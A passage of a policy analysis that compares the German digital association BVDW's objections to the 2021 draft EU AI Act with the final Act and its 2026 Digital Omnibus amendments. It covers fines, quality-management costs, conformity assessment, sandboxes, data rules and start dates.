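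Lawmakers have also added bans, for example on inferring employees' emotions at work. Two more apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and material showing child sexual abuse. Both include the sort of detail the BVDW requested. A provider breaks the law if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions.

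### Notices on web pages

Finally, the BVDW objected to the draft's coverage of software that sorts web pages and apps for advertisers, so that an article about hiking, for example, carries an advertisement for boots. It believed Article 52 would require websites to announce the use of this software in advance, which it considered impractical.

The article would almost certainly not have applied. The duty to inform people covered systems intended to interact with them, and this software analyses a page without exchanging anything with the visitor. It also does not recognise emotions, sort people by biometric features or produce deepfakes, as the other systems the article covered do. The only real argument for the BVDW's reading is that the draft did not define "interact", so someone could claim that a visitor interacts with the software by looking at an advertisement it has helped to place.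 But then spam filters and search rankings would need notices too, which is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's memorandum. The memorandum described the duties as minimal and gave chatbots and deepfakes as the main examples.

vzbv read the same rules and worried that they would miss too much. The draft defined emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, and biometric data as information that can identify a particular person. A shop could therefore analyse a customer's tone of voice or mouse movements without falling under the article, as long as the data did not identify anyone. This was a closer reading of the draft than the BVDW's, and it suggests that some advertising technology that does analyse people would also have escaped the duty.

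The corresponding Article 50 of the AI Act applies to systems that interact "directly" with people, which leaves little doubt that it doesn't cover sorting web pages. The definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data can identify someone, so a billboard that uses a camera to guess the age of passers-by and choose an advertisement is more likely to need a notice than under the draft.

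By 2026 the BVDW had turned to a more realistic concern, how AI-generated content should be labelled. It called the Act's definition of deepfakes very broad and feared that too many labels would confuse consumers. The definition covers realistic images of existing objects and places as well as people, so an advertiser that generates a convincing picture of a real hotel or car may have to label it.

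## What did the BVDW say about costs for small firms, testing and sandboxes?

The BVDW said the documentation and checks required for high-risk systems under the draft were disproportionate. It warned that investment in AI might no longer pay off, and that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could lose the efficiency gains that made AI attractive to them. It argued that start-ups needed relief even more because they have to find solutions quickly. The association accepted documentation and checks for uses that were risky enough, provided the requirements varied by field. It did not cite the cost estimates the Commission published with the draft.

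### The cost of one system

The estimates are in the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German text of the draft. They are for an average high-risk system, assumed to be worth about 170,000 euros. Meeting the requirements would cost its provider 6,000 to 7,000 euros, and verification might cost another 3,000 to 7,500, for a total of 9,000 to 14,500 euros, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The company using the system might also spend 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on staff time to supervise it.

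Many small software firms could absorb costs of this size, but the memorandum's estimate leaves out the quality management system that Article 17 of the draft required of every provider of a high-risk system. A quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, with named people responsible for them. In a study that the Commission funded for its impact assessment, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 euros a year to maintain it. A start-up with a single product and no such system would therefore pay 202,000 to 344,500 euros at the outset, which is more than the product is worth.

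This calculation supports the BVDW's argument better than anything in its own paper, but it is close to the worst case. The cost would fall hardest on a new company with one product. A firm with ten high-risk products could spread the initial cost, at 19,300 to 33,000 euros per product, and manufacturers of medical devices already need a quality management system. The draft also let providers scale the system to the size of their organisation.

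### The check before sale

The BVDW complained that "certification duties" could stifle innovation at an early stage, but it did not discuss the conformity assessment procedure in Article 43. Under the draft, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring software, would have carried out the assessment themselves.

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), an online copy of the annex as adopted, lists essentially the same steps as the draft. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the law. It then uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans for the system match the documentation. Afterwards it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which indicates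 that a product meets European rules.

Within Annex III, only biometric systems could require assessment by an outside body, and only if their providers had not fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing product check, which often involves an outside body. The AI Act keeps these rules, so a publisher that develops its own software for targeted job advertisements has to assess it but does not need a certificate.

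According to the European Commission, more than half of those who commented on enforcement in the 2020 consultation, business associations in particular, favoured combining self-assessment before sale with enforcement afterwards. Self-assessment still costs money, because someone has to understand the requirements and write the documentation. One of the draft's concessions to SMEs required outside bodies to consider the interests of small providers when setting fees, but this did not help providers that assessed their own systems, since they paid no such fees.

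### The fines

The BVDW objected to high fines without naming an amount. Morrison Foerster's *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines* (2021) reported that the maximum was 30 million euros or 6 percent of annual turnover, whichever was higher. The Commission's draft reserved this maximum for using a banned practice or breaking the data rules in Article 10. The final AI Act treats breaches of the data rules like breaches of other high-risk duties.

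| Breach | Draft of 2021 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data rules for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The change matters most to small companies, because the AI Act also caps their fines at the lower of the two amounts. If a firm with an annual turnover of 2 million euros trains its recruitment software on unsuitable data, the maximum fine is 60,000 euros under the AI Act, compared with 30 million euros, or fifteen times its turnover, under the draft. Authorities would probably not have imposed the full 30 million, since the draft required them to consider a company's size and economic viability, but a small firm could not have known in advance how much lower its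 fine would be.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees. The extension does not cover banned practices.

### Error-free data

Article 10 of the draft required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Taken literally, this was impossible. If a firm trained recruitment software on 100,000 old job applications, one person checking each for two minutes would need more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of work, and would still miss some mistakes. Under a recital in the draft, data only had to be "sufficiently" free of errors for its purpose, but recitals help interpret a law and cannot override its articles.

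The BVDW wanted fewer such obligations in advance. It argued that the law should concentrate on the finished system and leave companies a "safe environment" for training and testing in which they could make mistakes. It was right about the wording, but checking only the finished system can miss bias learned from the data. If a company has mostly hired men, software trained on its records may learn to prefer men. The software may then do very well when tested on other records from the same company, because it accurately reproduces the old decisions. Someone has to look at where the data came from to find the bias.

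The AI Act now requires data to be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore train a prototype on messy data and discard the prototype without breaking the Act, although the GDPR still applies to any personal data. If the company decides to sell the system, it must show that the data met this standard, so it has a reason to keep records from the start.

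Checking for discrimination can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. The draft already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to other systems and to the companies that use them. The BVDW's *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2025), a short paper dated 10 December, called this sensible but said that the strict conditions would require a lot of technical and organisational work. The final law includes the extension and keeps the conditions. For example, companies must first establish that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

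### What to write down, and when

The BVDW wanted tools that would help companies produce documentation quickly, and asked the Commission to limit the required documentation to what each sector needed. It cited Article 11, on technical documentation, and Article 13, which it mistakenly described as the article on record-keeping. Record-keeping is covered by Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. Article 13 covers the information that providers give to users. The mistake does not affect the argument, but the BVDW did not say which documents or records were unnecessary.

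The BVDW gave the example of a company that sells a basic program and adapts it for different customers. It thought the company should not have to meet the same obligations again if the program's architecture and purpose stayed the same. The draft partly allowed for this by requiring a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", a change that altered the system's purpose or affected its compliance with the requirements.

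Translating the menus of a recruitment program would not meet that definition. Retraining the program on each customer's past hiring decisions might, even with the same architecture and purpose, because one customer's decisions may be much more biased than another's. The BVDW's exemption was too broad because it would have covered both. The BVDW's complaint was still reasonable, since the draft did not explain how a provider could tell whether a change affected compliance.

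The 2026 amendments may create more work for companies that supply the basic program. If a customer turns it into a high-risk system, the customer becomes the provider, but the original supplier must hand over the necessary documentation, explain known faults and give technical access. The supplier can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Most of these duties were already in the AI Act, but the European Parliament and Council spelled them out and added fines for breaching them.

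The BVDW also suggested that companies document a system's effects "a posteriori", based on its use, instead of documenting data quality and robustness while developing the algorithm. This makes sense for a general image-recognition component that might end up in a toy or a hospital, although the draft's duties already depended on intended purpose and so did not apply to a component not yet intended for a high-risk use. For a finished recruitment system, waiting would be risky, because after two years a company may no longer know which data it used.

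The AI Act lets SMEs submit their technical documentation on a short form, which the Commission has to design, and the 2026 amendments give small mid-caps the same right. The amendments also let SMEs simplify parts of their quality management system, an option previously open only to companies with fewer than ten employees. This could be the most valuable relief, since the quality management system was by far the largest item in the cost calculation. SMEs with partner or linked enterprises can't use this option, so a start-up may not qualify if a larger company holds a quarter of its shares.

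In December 2025 the BVDW welcomed the planned relief as an important step but said it was unclear how practical the simplified procedures would be. That still depends on the Commission, because the law sets no deadline for the form or for the guidelines on quality management.

### Sandboxes and the real market

The BVDW did not ask for the regulatory sandboxes in the draft. It argued that investing on the basis of a temporary sandbox is not usually economically worthwhile, because it makes sense for companies to invest only in technology they can later sell, and AI products have to prove themselves on the market under real conditions.

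The European Commission reported that other business associations were prominent among those who welcomed sandboxes in the 2020 consultation. The BVDW's more negative position is also hard to reconcile with its wish for a safe environment in which companies can make mistakes, since a sandbox is meant to provide one. The BVDW seems to have judged sandboxes as a substitute for releasing products on the market, whereas the draft treated them as a stage before release.

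There were better reasons to doubt the scheme. The draft did not oblige any country to set up a sandbox. A company that took part remained liable for harm to others. It also had no assurance that its work there would count towards the conformity assessment, so it could have spent months working with an authority and still had to start the assessment from the beginning.

The AI Act deals with much of this. Every member state must have at least one sandbox, and SMEs can normally use it free of charge. At the end, participants receive a report they can use as evidence in the conformity assessment. If participants follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine them under the Act for breaches in the sandbox. They still have to pay for any damage they cause.

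The Act also permits tests under real conditions outside a sandbox, which the BVDW had found missing from the proposal. A provider of a system listed in Annex III submits a plan to the supervisory authority and can normally test for up to six months, with one extension of the same length. The people involved must give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions could work for software that ranks applicants at a few companies, but they would be awkward for targeted job advertising, where the provider might have to ask everyone who could see the advertisement for consent.

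The 2026 amendments allowed these tests for AI in products such as medical devices and let member states permit them for vehicles, aircraft and machinery. They also gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their sandboxes. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may now run a sandbox for the systems it supervises.

The BVDW was more positive in March 2026, when it expressly welcomed the Act's chapter on innovation, including the compulsory sandboxes and real-world testing. This may be because the law had improved since 2021, but the paper does not mention the earlier criticism.

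### The missing standards

The BVDW's 2021 statement called for quick progress on technical specifications. It barely explained this demand, which turned out to be one of its most important. Without harmonised standards, each company has to work out for itself how to test for accuracy or document its data. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but start-ups often cannot afford to.

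The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The European Parliament and Council say that this delay, along with delays in setting up national authorities, helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. The way European standards bodies write the standards has also been criticised. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more open.

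### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the rules would apply to uses listed in Annex III six months after the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products, they would apply twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

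The BVDW supported tying the rules' start date to the availability of standards, but not the details. It feared that the Commission could start the countdown to that date merely by publishing guidelines, and in March 2026 it also objected that the Commission alone would decide whether the available help was sufficient. It wanted the rules to start at least six months after harmonised standards were available, and criticised the fixed final dates because they would apply even if the standards were still missing.

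The BVDW also demanded a binding and predictable timetable. This conflicts with making the start date depend on the standards, because nobody could predict when they would be finished. Waiting for the standards spares companies from complying without guidance, but it makes planning difficult, and delays at the standards bodies could postpone protection for job applicants and borrowers indefinitely.

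Lawmakers chose predictability by dropping the link and fixing the start dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the final regulation, the Commission is to have standards and guidance ready in good time, but companies must comply even if it doesn't. The BVDW had also warned that negotiations over the whole package might run past the old deadline, and asked for a separate, urgent law to postpone it. Lawmakers did not split the package, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

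Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use them. This considerably benefits existing products but may also discourage improvements, as the BVDW feared when it wrote that any further development of a system could trigger a full reassessment.

The Commission had proposed that providers relying on the exemption in Article 6(3) should no longer have to register their systems in a public EU database. The BVDW agreed that this duty created work without protecting anyone's rights. The European Parliament and Council shortened the form but kept the duty because they considered it crucial for supervision and public accountability. There is a good reason for the duty, because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and without a register an authority might never learn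 that an exempted system existed.

The BVDW had even less success with the labelling of AI-generated content. The Commission proposed giving providers of existing generative systems six extra months to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The BVDW wanted a later start for all providers and for the companies that use such systems, including advertisers and agencies, which would have to adapt their own processes. The final law reduced the extension to four months, until 2 December 2026, and gave no extra time to companies that use the systems.

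In its December paper the BVDW also took up a request from online retail for a clear statement that ordinary fraud detection is not high-risk. It argued that such systems need frequent updates and could hardly function under the high-risk rules. Annex III already excludes the detection of financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring, and lawmakers left the wording unchanged. A program that blocks stolen credit cards should therefore not count as high-risk. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a shop also uses the program's fraud score to decide which customers may pay by invoice, since that resembles a credit check.

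The March paper's most ambitious proposal was an "innovation mandate", which would require national and European authorities to consider innovation, competitiveness and economic effects, as well as fundamental rights, whenever they enforced the Act. The BVDW argued that sandboxes and similar measures would achieve little if everyday supervision remained cautious and defensive. The paper does not explain what an authority should do when these aims conflict, for example when a profitable recruitment system discriminates against older applicants.

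The final regulation contains no general mandate of this kind, but it does require authorities to consider the economic viability of SMEs and small mid-caps when imposing penalties. It also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before ordering it to change a system, which is close to the cooperative supervision the BVDW had requested from that office.

Some critics of the Act thought the amendments did not go far enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. This is largely true of the requirements for Annex III uses. A provider of recruitment software, for example, will have to produce much the same evidence in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. It is less true for small companies, which gained simpler quality management, and for machinery makers, whose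 AI rules will move into their own sector's law. The last of the postponed rules take effect in August 2028, seven years after the BVDW's statement.
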